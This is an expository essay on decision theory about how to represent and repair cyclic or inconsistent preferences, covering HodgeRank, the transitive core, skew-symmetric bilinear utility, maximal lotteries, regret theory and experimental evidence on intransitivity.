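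The scores rank a above b above c, although the agent prefers c to a. They also discard the size of the cycle, so adding the same amount to all three strengths leaves the scores at 1/3, 0 and −1/3. A consistent agent that prefers a to b by 1/3, b to c by 1/3 and a to c by 2/3 has these scores too, and so does an agent with a cycle a hundred times as strong. Keeping only the scores therefore repairs the preferences by removing the cycle, but to represent the original strengths exactly, we have to store the cyclic part as well. For three outcomes, that takes one extra number. Ten outcomes have 45 strengths, and the scores contain only nine free numbers, so the cyclic part needs the other 36.

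Jiang and colleagues warn against trusting the scores when the cyclic part is large, because there is then no reason to think they are more informative than the cycles. By that standard, the ranking a, b, c for the 2–2–1 cycle deserves almost no trust.

The size of the cyclic part depends on how one measures the strength of a preference. Jiang and colleagues tested HodgeRank on six films from a large set of Netflix ratings. The cyclicity ratio was 0.77 when they measured strength as the average difference in stars between two films, and 0.30 when they used the share of viewers who rated one film higher minus the share who rated the other higher. They also report 1.15 for a third measure, but a part can't be larger than the whole, so either this is a slip or the two norms used different weights. The decomposition also identified one pair whose order was unreliable, *Witness* and *October Sky*.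 This was the only pair that belonged to triangles whose circulation was larger than the difference in scores, and the order of the two films changed from one measure to another.

Preferences can have a cyclic part without containing a cycle. Suppose an agent prefers a to b with strength 1, a to c with strength 1, and b to c with strength 10. These preferences are transitive, with a at the top. But the strengths are inconsistent, because the first and third imply that a should be preferred to c with strength 11. About a third of the squared strength is cyclic. The scores are 2/3 for a, 3 for b and −11/3 for c, so HodgeRank puts b first, although the agent prefers a to both of the others. Someone who cares only about the direction of preferences will find this unacceptable. It is easier to defend if the strengths are amounts of money, because then the size of b's advantage over c matters.

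When some comparisons are missing, preferences can be inconsistent around a longer loop even if no triangle is inconsistent. Suppose an agent prefers a to b, b to c, c to d and d to a, each with strength 1, and has compared no other pairs. No three outcomes have all been compared with one another, so checking triangles can't detect the inconsistency. Jiang and colleagues call this kind of inconsistency *harmonic*, and the kind that shows up in triangles *curl*. Curl is often confined to similar options. In their example, a group of gourmets disagree about hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and about caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer anything in the second list to anything in the first. A ranking of their tastes is then reliable between the two lists but not within them. Separating curl from harmonic inconsistency can take time proportional to n⁹, far more than finding the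 scores. If the agent has compared every pair, there is no harmonic part and the separation is unnecessary.

*Evaluating Visual Properties via Robust HodgeRank* (2014) prefers the method to PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, because PageRank produces a ranking without measuring how inconsistent the data are. niplav rejects PageRank because it doesn't always rank the best option first, even when the preferences are consistent.

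As niplav describes it, Aird and Shovelain (2020) use a continuous version of the same idea. They imagine a space of possible situations, with wealth along one axis and security along the other. An arrow at each point shows the change that the agent would like. If the agent is consistent, the arrows all point uphill on a single landscape, whose height is utility. If the arrows swirl, the agent can follow them around a loop to where it began, which would be impossible if every step went uphill. Helmholtz decomposition, a tool from physics of which HodgeRank is the version for graphs, splits the arrows into a part that points uphill and a part that swirls. The arrows describe only small changes, so they don't directly show how the agent compares two distant situations.

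### Comparing the two repairs

niplav tested both repairs against a list of criteria, much as theorists of voting do with electoral systems. To apply HodgeRank to graphs without strengths, he gave every arrow a strength of 1 and ranked the outcomes by their scores.

| Criterion | Fewest edits | HodgeRank |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves a consistent ranking as it is | Yes | Yes |
| Runs in polynomial time | No, unless all NP problems are easy | Yes |
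| Returns a single answer | No, up to n! | Yes, if ties are allowed |
| Keeps a dominating group on top | Yes | Conjectured |
| Keeps every maximal consistent part | No | No |

A dominating group is a set of outcomes that the agent strictly prefers to everything outside the set, even if its preferences within the set are inconsistent. niplav proved that the minimal-edit repair always ranks such a group above all other outcomes. For HodgeRank, he found no exception in any graph with up to five outcomes, or in random samples of graphs with up to 13. The HodgeRank finding applies only when all the arrows have equal strength. In the example with strengths 1, 1 and 10, a is a dominating group on its own, but HodgeRank ranks it second.

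A maximal consistent part is a set of outcomes that the agent ranks completely and consistently, and that would lose one of those properties if we added any other outcome. For example, somebody might have consistent preferences among fruits and among dairy products, but not over food in general. A repair keeps a part if at least one of the rankings it returns orders that part as the agent did. Neither HodgeRank nor the minimal-edit repair always keeps these parts, though it seems reasonable to ask this of a repair. Suppose an agent prefers d to c, c to a, a to d, c to b, and b to d, and cannot compare a with b. The outcomes c and d form a maximal consistent part. But the two rankings closest to the agent's preferences both put c first and d last, because reversing the preference for d over c removes both cycles, while keeping it would require changing two other preferences. In niplav's experiments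 with small graphs, the minimal-edit repair kept more of these parts on average than HodgeRank did.

No method could keep them all without returning an enormous number of rankings, as niplav proves with the following construction.

1. Take k separate cycles of three outcomes and stack them, so that the agent prefers every outcome in a higher cycle to every outcome in a lower one.
2. A maximal consistent part contains exactly two outcomes from each cycle. All three would include the loop, and if there were fewer than two we could add another. There are three ways to choose two outcomes from each cycle, so there are 3ᵏ such parts.
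3. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three arrows in each cycle. It can therefore keep at most 2ᵏ of the parts.
4. Keeping all of them requires at least 3ᵏ/2ᵏ = 1.5ᵏ rankings.

With 30 outcomes that is at least 58 rankings, and with 300 it is about 4 × 10¹⁷. Since 1.5ᵏ grows faster than any polynomial, no method that keeps every maximal consistent part can return only polynomially many rankings. Such a method can't run in polynomial time either, because it has to write out every ranking.

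I think this result is less of an obstacle than it sounds. The number of rankings grows so quickly because the criterion combines choices from unrelated cycles in every possible way. If we only wanted each single preference to appear in at least one ranking, two rankings would be enough: one that orders each cycle a, b, c and another that orders each cycle c, a, b. niplav also points out that the maximal consistent parts can be described briefly by listing the three options for each cycle separately. The theorem rules out writing out the rankings one by one, but perhaps not describing them compactly.

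HodgeRank has another weakness if the agent consists of several subagents whose ratings it averages, because a subagent can gain by exaggerating its preferences. Suppose each of three subagents rates only two of the outcomes, and together they produce a cycle with equal strengths, so all the scores are 0. niplav shows that the subagent that prefers a to b can exaggerate this preference and add a low rating for c, which changes the scores to 1, 0 and −1, with a on top. This makes HodgeRank a poor way to settle a conflict between subagents, at least if they know how it works.

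### Does a repair discover a preference or create one?

The case for repair is strongest if the agent really has a consistent ranking and its cycles are mistakes. Suppose the agent compares every pair of outcomes and gets each comparison wrong independently with the same probability ε < 1/2. If a candidate ranking disagrees with k of the N comparisons, the probability of the observed comparisons under that ranking is εᵏ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, which is highest when k is smallest. The minimal-edit repair therefore finds the most likely true ranking. Even under these assumptions, if the comparisons form a single cycle of three outcomes, three rankings tie for most likely.

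Cycles need not be mistakes, however. An agent that decides by majority vote among three criteria may be applying its rule perfectly, in which case there is no hidden ranking for a repair to recover. Jiang and colleagues likewise don't treat the cyclic part of the data as noise by default. The candidate with three job offers had a sensible reason for each preference. If the preference for the assistant post over the full professorship were the weakest, the weighted repair would overrule it. But on reflection the candidate might keep that preference, because the $1,000 difference matters, and decide that the error was ignoring a $500 difference twice. The graph alone can't determine which preferences should be revised.

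Using a repair to make a decision can fairly be defended on the grounds that the agent has to take some job, and a principled rule for breaking the cycle is better than an arbitrary one, but this doesn't show that the result is what the agent wanted all along.

niplav's work on changing world models contains a case in which a repair clearly creates a preference. Suppose an agent prefers d to c with strength 0.16 and d to e with strength 0.12, and has never compared c with e. HodgeRank infers that e is better than c by 0.04. The agent then learns that d was a confused concept and that no such thing exists. If it applied HodgeRank before the discovery, it still prefers e to c. If it waited until afterwards, it has no preference between them. The two versions of the agent have had the same experiences and the same initial preferences, and differ only in when they carried out the repair.

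### Keeping only the uncontested preferences

A more cautious approach is to remove the preferences that are in doubt and leave the rest incomplete. Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, defines such a method for agents that have compared every pair. The core keeps x as at least as good as y if and only if, for every outcome z,

- z ≿ x implies z ≿ y, and
- y ≿ z implies x ≿ z.

For the core to rank x at least as high as y, anything at least as good as x must also be at least as good as y, and x must be at least as good as anything that y is at least as good as. If the agent strictly prefers one outcome in every pair, the core drops exactly those preferences that belong to a loop of three outcomes.

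For the 2–2–1 cycle, the core contains no preference between different outcomes. If we add an outcome d that the agent prefers to a, b and c, the core keeps those three preferences but does not rank a, b and c against each other. The method ignores strengths, so it also leaves unchanged the transitive preferences with strengths 1, 1 and 10.

Nishimura proves that the core is the only rule that satisfies a set of six axioms. Its caution comes mainly from two of them. *Prudence* forbids inferring that x is at least as good as y unless the agent's choices revealed this. The *principle of revealed preferences* requires the rule to keep any preference that is not part of a cycle. The other four require that relabelling the outcomes, reversing all the preferences, or adding and removing outcomes affect the result in a regular way. HodgeRank and the minimal-edit repair both violate prudence whenever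 they reverse an arrow.

A drawback of the core is that it may retain very few preferences. The agent in the earlier example prefers a to b, a to c, b to c, b to d, c to d, and d to a. The minimal-edit repair reverses only the last of these and returns a complete ranking. The transitive core keeps only the preference for b over c, because each of the others is part of a loop of three. If the preference for d over a was a slip, the core discards four good preferences along with it. If it wasn't, the core avoids ranking a above d against the agent's preference.

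Nishimura assumes that the agent has a true, consistent ranking and that its cycles come from mistakes, but his method doesn't depend on this assumption. In *The Rational Core of Preference Relations*, Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok (2018) interpret the core as the comparisons the agent is sure of, as opposed to the hard ones that lead it into inconsistency. They define it as the largest part S of the relation R such that if the agent holds p at least as good as q, and is sure that q is at least as good as r, then it holds p at least as good as r. The same must be true if the agent is sure of the first comparison instead of the second. Taking the largest transitive part of R would not work, because in a cycle of three we could keep any one of the comparisons, and would again have to choose for the agent. Their definition also covers agents that have not compared every pair, and they extend it to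 lotteries by requiring the core to satisfy independence.

### Where arrows and strengths stop being enough

Extending a weighted graph to lotteries requires another rule. With two outcomes, a and b, the obvious rule is that an agent that prefers a to b prefers whichever lottery gives a higher chance of a, and an agent that prefers b to a prefers whichever gives a lower chance of a. Under this rule, no weight on the arrow between a and b can represent niplav's two-outcome agent, because it prefers a 75% chance of a to a 25% chance, but a 30% chance to a 70% chance.

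The agent violates independence, even though its preferences between a and b for certain could be orderly. It prefers a 75% chance of a to a 25% chance. Suppose each of these lotteries is played with probability 0.8, and a fair coin otherwise decides between a and b. The chances of a are now 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 70% and 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 30%. Independence requires the agent to prefer the 70% chance, but it prefers the 30% chance. The graph has only two dots, so it has no loop for a repair to break.

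## Can one numerical function represent cyclic preferences over lotteries?

A single numerical function can represent cyclic preferences if it takes two lotteries at a time. Such a function, φ(p, q), is positive when the agent prefers p to q, and φ(a, b), φ(b, c) and φ(c, a) can all be positive at once. A utility function can't represent this cycle because it assigns one number to each lottery, and u(a) > u(b) > u(c) > u(a) is impossible. As *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences* (2024) recounts, the economist Wayne Shafer showed in 1974 that preferences without transitivity can be represented by a function of pairs.

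Using pairs doesn't save any space on its own. We can turn any complete relation into such a function by writing 1 when the agent prefers p, −1 when it prefers q and 0 when it is indifferent, but this only copies out the list of pairs. The saving comes from requiring φ to be linear in each lottery. Germain Kreweras suggested this in 1961, and the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, working independently, supplied the axioms in 1982. Fishburn (1988), in *Expected Utility*, calls the result skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility. The name describes its two properties:

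- Skew-symmetry: φ(q, p) = −φ(p, q). Preferring p to q by 2 is the same as preferring q to p by −2, and φ(p, p) is always 0.
- Bilinearity: φ(αp + (1−α)r, q) = αφ(p, q) + (1−α)φ(r, q), and likewise for mixtures in the second place.

The values for pairs of outcomes then determine all the others:

φ(p, q) = Σ p(x) q(y) φ(x, y),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of outcomes. In other words, if we draw x from p and y from q independently, φ(p, q) is the average strength of the preference for x over y.

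This is the further rule needed for the 2–2–1 cycle. When the agent compares an even chance of a or b with getting c for certain, φ(½a + ½b, c) = ½ × (−1) + ½ × 2 = ½. This is positive, so the agent prefers the gamble.

An SSB function over n outcomes needs n(n−1)/2 numbers, one for each pair. These are the weights on the arrows of the preference graph, and bilinearity extends them to lotteries. Ten outcomes need 45 numbers, or 44 if we fix the scale, compared with eight for a consistent agent. An observer also needs more data to learn the preferences. The VC dimension for ten outcomes is 45, because φ(p, q) is a weighted sum of 45 unknown numbers and the 45 comparisons between sure outcomes can have any combination of answers. With ε and δ at 5%, the earlier formula gives a sample of about 960 comparisons, up to a constant factor, compared with 240 for a consistent agent. Cyclic preferences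 over lotteries are therefore learnable if an SSB function can represent them.

Expected utility is the special case φ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y), so φ(p, q) is the difference between the expected utilities of p and q. Fishburn's test for this case is whether φ(p, q) + φ(q, r) + φ(r, p) = 0 for all lotteries p, q and r. The outcomes in the 2–2–1 cycle fail the test because their sum is 5. In the Hodge decomposition, expected utility is the case where the strengths have no cyclic part.

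### The axioms behind the function

Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, prove that an SSB function represents a preference relation if and only if the relation satisfies three axioms. (Fishburn's original versions differ slightly.)

1. Continuity. If the agent strictly prefers p to q, it still does after a small enough change to either lottery.
2. Convexity. If p is better than both q and r, it is better than every mixture of q and r. The same is true with "worse than", "at least as good as" or "at most as good as" in place of "better than".
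3. Symmetry. In the triangle formed by any three lotteries, the agent's lines of indifference are either parallel or all pass through one point, which may lie outside the triangle.

Convexity is much weaker than independence. It concerns only comparisons between mixtures and one fixed lottery, whereas independence concerns mixing a third lottery into both sides of a comparison.

Symmetry is the hardest axiom to motivate. Brandl and Brandt quote Fishburn's justification that the degree to which p is preferred to q should be the negative of the degree to which q is preferred to p. Fishburn was unsure whether to regard this "more as a convention than a testable hypothesis". But the axiom does exclude some possible agents, such as one Brandl and Brandt describe that faces only two outcomes, a and b, and prefers p to q only when the probability of a is more than 2/3 under p and less than 1/3 under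 q. This agent's preferences satisfy continuity and convexity, but no SSB function represents them.

The function φ is unique up to multiplication by a positive number. The condition φ(p, p) = 0 fixes its zero, whereas the zero point of a utility function is arbitrary. Strengths of 4, 4 and 2 therefore describe the same agent as 2, 2 and 1, but strengths of 1, 1 and 1 describe a different agent. We can tell these two agents apart without asking what they would pay, by the method we used for tea, coffee and milk. We offer each agent a choice between c for certain and a lottery that gives a with probability α and b otherwise. The 2–2–1 agent is indifferent when −α + 2(1−α) = 0, which means α = 2/3, and the 1–1–1 agent is indifferent at α = 1/2. We can therefore infer the ratios of the strengths from choices between gambles, just as we can infer the ratios of utility differences for a consistent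 agent.

With three outcomes, the possible lotteries form a triangle, and an agent's preferences depend on where its indifference lines meet. Fishburn draws the main cases. If the lines are parallel, the agent maximises expected utility. If they meet at a point outside the triangle, its preferences are transitive but violate independence. If they meet at a point inside, its preferences are cyclic, and it is indifferent between the lottery at that point and every other lottery.

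### A lottery that no other lottery beats

In the 2–2–1 cycle, the agent prefers another outcome to each of a, b and c. But it doesn't strictly prefer anything to the lottery p* that gives a with probability 2/5, b with probability 1/5 and c with probability 2/5:

- φ(p*, a) = 1/5 × (−2) + 2/5 × 1 = 0
- φ(p*, b) = 2/5 × 2 + 2/5 × (−2) = 0
- φ(p*, c) = 2/5 × (−1) + 1/5 × 2 = 0

Every other lottery q is a mixture of a, b and c, so φ(p*, q) = 0 by linearity. This makes p* a *maximal lottery*, meaning that the agent strictly prefers no other lottery to it. In a cycle of three, the probability of each outcome is proportional to the strength of the preference between the other two. Outcome b has the smallest probability because the preference between c and a is the weakest, with strength 1. If all three strengths were 1, each outcome would have probability 1/3.

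A maximal lottery exists for any finite set of outcomes. Suppose two players each secretly name an outcome. If the first names x and the second names y, the second pays the first φ(x, y) dollars, or receives money if φ(x, y) is negative. Players may randomise, so every lottery is a strategy, and φ(p, q) is the average payment when they use p and q. The minimax theorem, which von Neumann proved in 1928, implies that there is an amount v such that the first player can guarantee receiving at least v on average and the second can guarantee paying no more than v on average. Skew-symmetry makes the game the same for both players, as in rock–paper–scissors. If v were positive, the second player could also guarantee an average profit by using the first player's strategy, which is impossible because one player's gain is the other's loss. For the same reason, v can't be negative. So v is 0, and the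 first player has a maximal lottery p*, for which φ(p*, q) is at least 0 for every q.

The argument requires that the agent can choose any mixture. If it has to take a, b or c outright, it still prefers another option to the one it takes. When mixtures are available, symmetry isn't necessary. Brandl and Brandt cite Hugo Sonnenschein's 1971 theorem that continuous and convex preferences have a maximal element in every closed, bounded and convex set of lotteries.

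An agent may not strictly prefer a maximal lottery to the alternatives. The 2–2–1 agent is indifferent between p* and a, and between p* and b, although it prefers a to b. In the triangle of lotteries, its lines of indifference all pass through p*. It prefers p to q whenever the shorter way around p* from p to q runs in the direction from a to b to c.

With more outcomes, the maximal lottery can give some of them zero probability. Brandl and Brandt describe 100 delegates who vote on four budget proposals. A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10, and C beats A by 10. D loses to A and to C by 80 votes each, but beats B by 10. If we use these margins as φ, the maximal lottery p* is 1/6 A, 1/6 B and 2/3 C, with zero probability on D, and φ(p*, D) is 65. Because a budget is divisible, the delegates can blend the three proposals in these proportions instead of drawing lots.

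Voting theorists use the same calculation as a voting rule. The maximal lottery is nearly always unique, and *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021) states that it is always unique when the number of voters is odd and their preferences are strict. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) proves that, for ordinary elections with a finite number of voters, this is the only rule that satisfies two consistency conditions. The first is that if two groups of voters separately reach the same result, merging the groups doesn't change it. The second is that nobody can manipulate the result by adding near-copies of an option. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) applies the rule to comparisons between AI agents.

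### Why a cycle breaks independence

The 2–2–1 agent prefers a to b with strength 2. Now replace half of each side with c, so that the choice is between ½a + ½c and ½b + ½c:

φ(½a + ½c, ½b + ½c) = ¼ [φ(a, b) + φ(a, c) + φ(c, b) + φ(c, c)] = ¼ (2 − 1 − 2 + 0) = −¼.

The agent now prefers the lottery with b, which violates the independence axiom. Both lotteries give c the same probability, but φ compares them as independent draws, so one can yield c when the other doesn't. Because the agent prefers c to a and b to c, these cases favour the lottery with b.

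Every SSB preference with a cycle violates independence somewhere. For any lotteries p, q and r, and any α between 0 and 1, bilinearity and skew-symmetry give

φ(αp + (1−α)r, αq + (1−α)r) = α [αφ(p, q) − (1−α)(φ(q, r) + φ(r, p))].

1. Suppose the agent has a cycle of strict preferences, of any length. Its strict preference cannot be transitive, because following the chain all the way round would then make some lottery better than itself. So there are lotteries with p ≻ q and q ≻ r, but not p ≻ r.
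2. In terms of φ, this means that φ(p, q) > 0, φ(q, r) > 0 and φ(r, p) ≥ 0.
3. As α approaches 0, the bracket approaches −(φ(q, r) + φ(r, p)), which is negative. For small enough α, the agent therefore prefers αq + (1−α)r to αp + (1−α)r, although it prefers p to q. This contradicts independence.

In the 2–2–1 cycle, the bracket for a and b is 2α − 3(1−α), which is negative when α is below 0.6. The agent's preference for a over b therefore reverses when both lotteries give c more than a 40% chance. The maximal lottery gives c exactly a 40% chance, and at that value the two mixtures lie on a line through the hub.

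### The Allais choices without a cycle

The converse is false, because an SSB agent can violate independence without having a cycle. Write x for $5 million, y for $1 million and z for nothing, and let φ(x, y) = 1, φ(y, z) = 11 and φ(x, z) = 13. For the four Allais lotteries,

- φ(L1, L2) = 0.10 × φ(y, x) + 0.01 × φ(y, z) = −0.10 + 0.11 = 0.01
- φ(L4, L3) = 0.10 × 0.11 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.89 × 13 − 0.90 × 0.11 × 11 = 0.011 + 1.157 − 1.089 = 0.079

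The agent prefers L1 to L2 and L4 to L3, as many people do. Under expected utility, φ(x, z) would have to be 1 + 11 = 12. φ(L4, L3) would then be −0.01, so the agent would prefer L3 to L4. With the other two values fixed, any φ(x, z) above about 12.11 gives the common pattern of preferences.

The lines of indifference meet outside the triangle, so these preferences are transitive. Fishburn shows that a transitive SSB preference always has a simpler form, *weighted linear utility*, in which each outcome has a utility u and a weight w. When all the weights are positive, the agent prefers the lottery with the larger ratio of expected utility to expected weight. Here we can use utilities of 13, 11 and 0 for x, y and z, with weights of 7, 6 and 1. The ratio is 1.8333 for L1 and 1.8331 for L2, but 0.78 for L3 and 0.81 for L4. Modelling such an agent takes only two numbers per outcome, so 45 pairwise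 strengths are unnecessary.

### Regret and differences between attributes

In 1982, David Bell and, independently, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed an explanation for why the strength for x over z would be more than the sum of the two smaller steps. In their account, now known as regret theory, people care about both what they receive and what they would have received if they had chosen differently. Getting nothing when the other option would have paid $5 million is worse than getting nothing when the other option would also have paid nothing. The function φ(x, y) combines the ordinary preference for x over y with this regret or rejoicing, so a large gap can count for more than the smaller gaps that make it up.

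Brandl and Brandt note that regret theory coincides with SSB utility when the options are independent lotteries. The two theories differ when the same chance event decides both options. Suppose a single draw determines the column for all four Allais lotteries. In the 89% column, L1 and L2 pay the same, and so do L3 and L4, so there is nothing to regret. In the other two columns, L1 pays the same as L3, and L2 pays the same as L4. An agent that follows regret theory with φ values of 1, 11 and 13 then prefers L1 to L2 and L3 to L4, each by 0.01, so the Allais pattern disappears. A test of regret theory must therefore specify whether one draw or two decide the prizes.

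Regret can also produce a cycle among options with identical chances. Fishburn gives this example in a survey of later work on preference, with four equally likely states of the world (the names f, g, h and k are added here):

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | $10,000 | $9,000 | $8,000 | $7,000 |
| g | $9,000 | $8,000 | $7,000 | $10,000 |
| h | $8,000 | $7,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 |
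| k | $7,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 | $8,000 |

In three of the four states, f pays $1,000 more than g, g more than h, h more than k, and k more than f. In the remaining state, the first option in each pair pays $3,000 less than the second. If a $3,000 gap matters less than three times as much as a $1,000 gap, the agent prefers each option to the next in a cycle, and the cycle reverses if it matters more than three times as much. But each option gives an equal chance of the same four prizes, so all four are the same lottery p. Since φ(p, p) = 0, SSB utility over lotteries requires the agent to be indifferent between them.

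*Nontransitive measurable utility for decision under uncertainty* (1989) derives this state-by-state version from the statistician Leonard Savage's axioms for expected utility, after weakening his ordering axiom. *Decision Analysis under States-Additive SSB Preferences* (1987) reports that such preferences reduce to expected utility if they are transitive, so any departure from expected utility in this version requires giving up transitivity.

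The psychologist Amos Tversky's additive difference model has almost the same form, with attributes in place of states. The agent compares x with y one attribute at a time and prefers x when

Σ φᵢ(uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)) > 0,

where uᵢ scores the options on attribute i. Each φᵢ increases with the difference and satisfies φᵢ(−d) = −φᵢ(d). If every φᵢ simply multiplies the difference by a constant, the model reduces to ordinary utility. Otherwise it can produce cycles. Take the candidate with three job offers. Suppose that one step in rank counts for 3 and two steps for 4, while a $500 difference in salary counts for 1 and a $1,000 difference for 5. The candidate then prefers full professor to associate by 3 − 1 = 2, associate to assistant by 2, and assistant to full by 5 − 4 = 1, which is the 2–2–1 cycle. The candidate applies one fixed rule throughout, and the cycle arises because doubling a difference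 doesn't double its importance.

In the extreme case, only the direction of each difference matters, and the agent chooses whichever option is better on more attributes. Fishburn describes a 1954 study by Kenneth May, who asked 62 college students to compare three hypothetical marriage partners. The first was very intelligent, plain and well off; the second was intelligent, very good-looking and poor; and the third was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. Seventeen students made cyclic choices, and all 17 chose the partner in each pair who was better on two of the three criteria.

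### Do people really have cyclic preferences?

Tversky's 1969 experiment is the best-known evidence that people have cyclic preferences over lotteries. He used five lotteries in which a higher chance of winning came with a slightly smaller prize. The table shows how often one of his participants chose the lottery in the row over the lottery in the column. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the figures.

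| Lottery | over b | over c | over d | over e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: 7/24 chance of $5.00 | 75% | 70% | 45% | 15% |
| b: 8/24 chance of $4.75 | | 85% | 65% | 40% |
| c: 9/24 chance of $4.50 | | | 80% | 60% |
| d: 10/24 chance of $4.25 | | | | 85% |
| e: 11/24 chance of $4.00 | | | | |

This person usually chose the bigger prize when the chances were close, and so preferred a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e. But between a and e, they chose e 85% of the time, as it had a much higher chance of winning. Tversky had predicted such cycles on the theory that people ignore small differences in probability. He first tested 18 students and invited back the eight whose answers suggested a cycle. Each made every comparison 20 times over five weekly sessions. He took a person to prefer whichever option they chose more than half the time, and reported statistically significant cycles for five of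 the eight.

A simple SSB function predicts nearly the same choices. Let φ(x, y) = 1 whenever x is the larger prize, however small the difference. The agent then prefers whichever lottery is more likely to pay more than the other, a rule that Brandl and Brandt single out for its role in group decisions. Lottery a pays more than b whenever a wins, which has a probability of 29%, while b pays more only if b wins and a doesn't, which has a probability of 24%. So the agent prefers a to b, and by similar calculations b to c, c to d and d to e. But e pays more than a with a probability of 32%, and a pays more than e with a probability of 29%, so the agent prefers e to a. The rule matches nine of the ten majority choices in the table, all except b against e. One participant is weak evidence for a theory, but the example shows that preferences over lotteries can be cyclic even when preferences over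 prizes are transitive.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that the data don't establish cycles. In their example, a student offers his adviser two meeting places at a time. She chooses the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two thirds of the time. She always picks the place closest to where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building on each of three days. Her preferences are transitive on every occasion but change from day to day, so counting majorities over time produces a cycle, as it can with three voters.

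They therefore test whether some mixture of rankings could have produced a person's choices. If P(x, y) is the probability that the person chooses x over y, any such mixture must satisfy

P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1

for every three options, and with up to five options this condition is also sufficient. For the adviser, the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which the condition just allows. For Tversky's participant and the lotteries a, d and e, it is 0.45 + 0.85 − 0.15 = 1.15. That is over the limit, but with 20 choices per pair, chance could easily account for this person's violations (p = 0.34). Of Tversky's eight participants, only one violated the condition significantly in this analysis, with another on the borderline.

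Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. They used three sets of lotteries: an updated version of Tversky's, one with equal expected values, and one with prizes such as sandwiches and films. Two of the 54 resulting data sets violated the condition significantly, both from the same student. In simulations, the test detected randomly chosen violations about 77% of the time, so low power is unlikely to fully explain why they found so few.

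They also warn against measuring intransitivity by counting cycles. Suppose someone prefers larger whole numbers to smaller ones, from 0 to 101, with one exception. If they prefer 0 to 2, there is one cycle of three numbers. If they instead prefer 0 to 101, there are 100 such cycles, although reversing that one preference would remove them all. In *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) object to another numerical index of intransitivity because it isn't based on any model of how people choose.

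A person can pass the test without having transitive preferences. Someone with cyclic preferences who chose against them by mistake a third of the time would choose exactly as the adviser did. Ranyard and colleagues argue this point by fitting models that predict cycles, including a simplified additive difference model, to data from Tversky and four replications. One of the models that predict majority cycles fitted best for two thirds of the participants for whom the models made predictions. They also report an earlier analysis by Daniel Cavagnaro and Clintin Davis-Stober, who co-wrote the 2011 critique. It found strong evidence against the mixture of rankings for three of Tversky's eight participants and about a quarter of those in the replications.

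So the critics seem right that most people's choices in these experiments fit changing but transitive preferences, though a minority probably have cyclic preferences. Tversky designed these lotteries to produce cycles, so we can't infer from the experiments how common cycles are in everyday choices.

### What SSB utility cannot express

With only two outcomes, the formula for φ reduces to

φ(p, q) = φ(a, b) × (p(a) − q(a)).

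An agent that prefers a to b must therefore prefer whichever lottery gives a higher chance of a. This rules out niplav's two-outcome agent, which prefers the higher chance of a in one pair of gambles and the lower chance in another. It also means an SSB agent's preferences can be inconsistent only if there are at least three outcomes.

SSB utility can't represent incomparability either, because φ(p, q) is always a number, and 0 means indifference. It can partly imitate incomparability, since φ between the apple and the orange can be 0 whether or not we take away the penny. But it can't represent Aumann's cocoa drinker, who has no preference over a whole range of probabilities, because φ changes linearly with the chance of coffee and crosses 0 only once. *Bilinear utility and a threshold structure for nontransitive preferences* avoids this by dropping skew-symmetry. φ(p, q) and φ(q, p) can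 then both be negative, which allows a range of probabilities with no strict preference either way.

A person who won't accept any risk of death for a second candy bar violates the continuity axiom, so ordinary SSB utility can't represent their preferences. *Nonstandard Nontransitive Utility on Mixture Sets* drops this axiom and lets the function take values in an extension of the real numbers.

Since φ takes only two lotteries as inputs, it cannot represent a preference between them that depends on what else is on the menu. Brandl and Brandt prove that agents that always choose a maximal lottery satisfy a consistency condition across menus. If such an agent chooses a lottery from a set of mixtures, it will also choose that lottery from any convex subset that contains the lottery. The customer who orders steak only when frog's legs are available violates this condition.

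An agent that decides between lotteries by majority vote among three utility functions can have a cycle over a, b and c. If it does, no function φ can represent its preferences over lotteries. Mixing the same third lottery into both options doesn't change which of them has the higher expected utility under any of the three functions, so it doesn't change the vote. The agent therefore satisfies independence, which every SSB preference with a cycle violates. Brandl and Brandt's delegates avoid the problem by adding up their votes on pairs of proposals and then extending the totals to mixtures. If they voted directly on the mixtures, there might be no maximal one.

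## Is there a representation that covers every preference relation over lotteries?

Yes, if we may use as many utility functions as we like. Suppose an agent decides by majority vote among three utility functions and has cyclic preferences as a result. SSB utility cannot represent this agent, but the three functions and the voting rule describe it completely. Two theorems, from 2016 and 2019, extend the idea from majority votes to almost any preference relation.

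### Three utility functions and a majority vote

Suppose an agent has three utility functions over the outcomes a, b and c:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| u₂ | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| u₃ | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose an agent has three utility functions over the outcomes a, b and c. From best to worst, the first ranks them a, b, c, the second b, c, a, and the third c, a, b. The agent holds a lottery p to be at least as good as a lottery q when p's expected utility is at least as high as q's under two or more of the functions. Economists often call such functions the agent's "selves".

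The agent prefers a to b because u₁ and u₃ both rank a higher. It prefers b to c because of u₁ and u₂, and c to a because of u₂ and u₃. So its preferences form a cycle, but it satisfies the other three axioms:

- Completeness. If p is not at least as good as q, then at least two functions rank q strictly above p, so q is at least as good as p.
- Continuity. Suppose the lotteries pₖ approach p, the lotteries qₖ approach q, and pₖ ≿ qₖ for every k. There are only three pairs of functions, so some pair favours pₖ for infinitely many k. Expected utility has no jumps, so the same pair ranks p at least as high as q.
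- Independence. As we saw when comparing this agent with SSB utility, mixing the same third lottery into both options doesn't change the vote.

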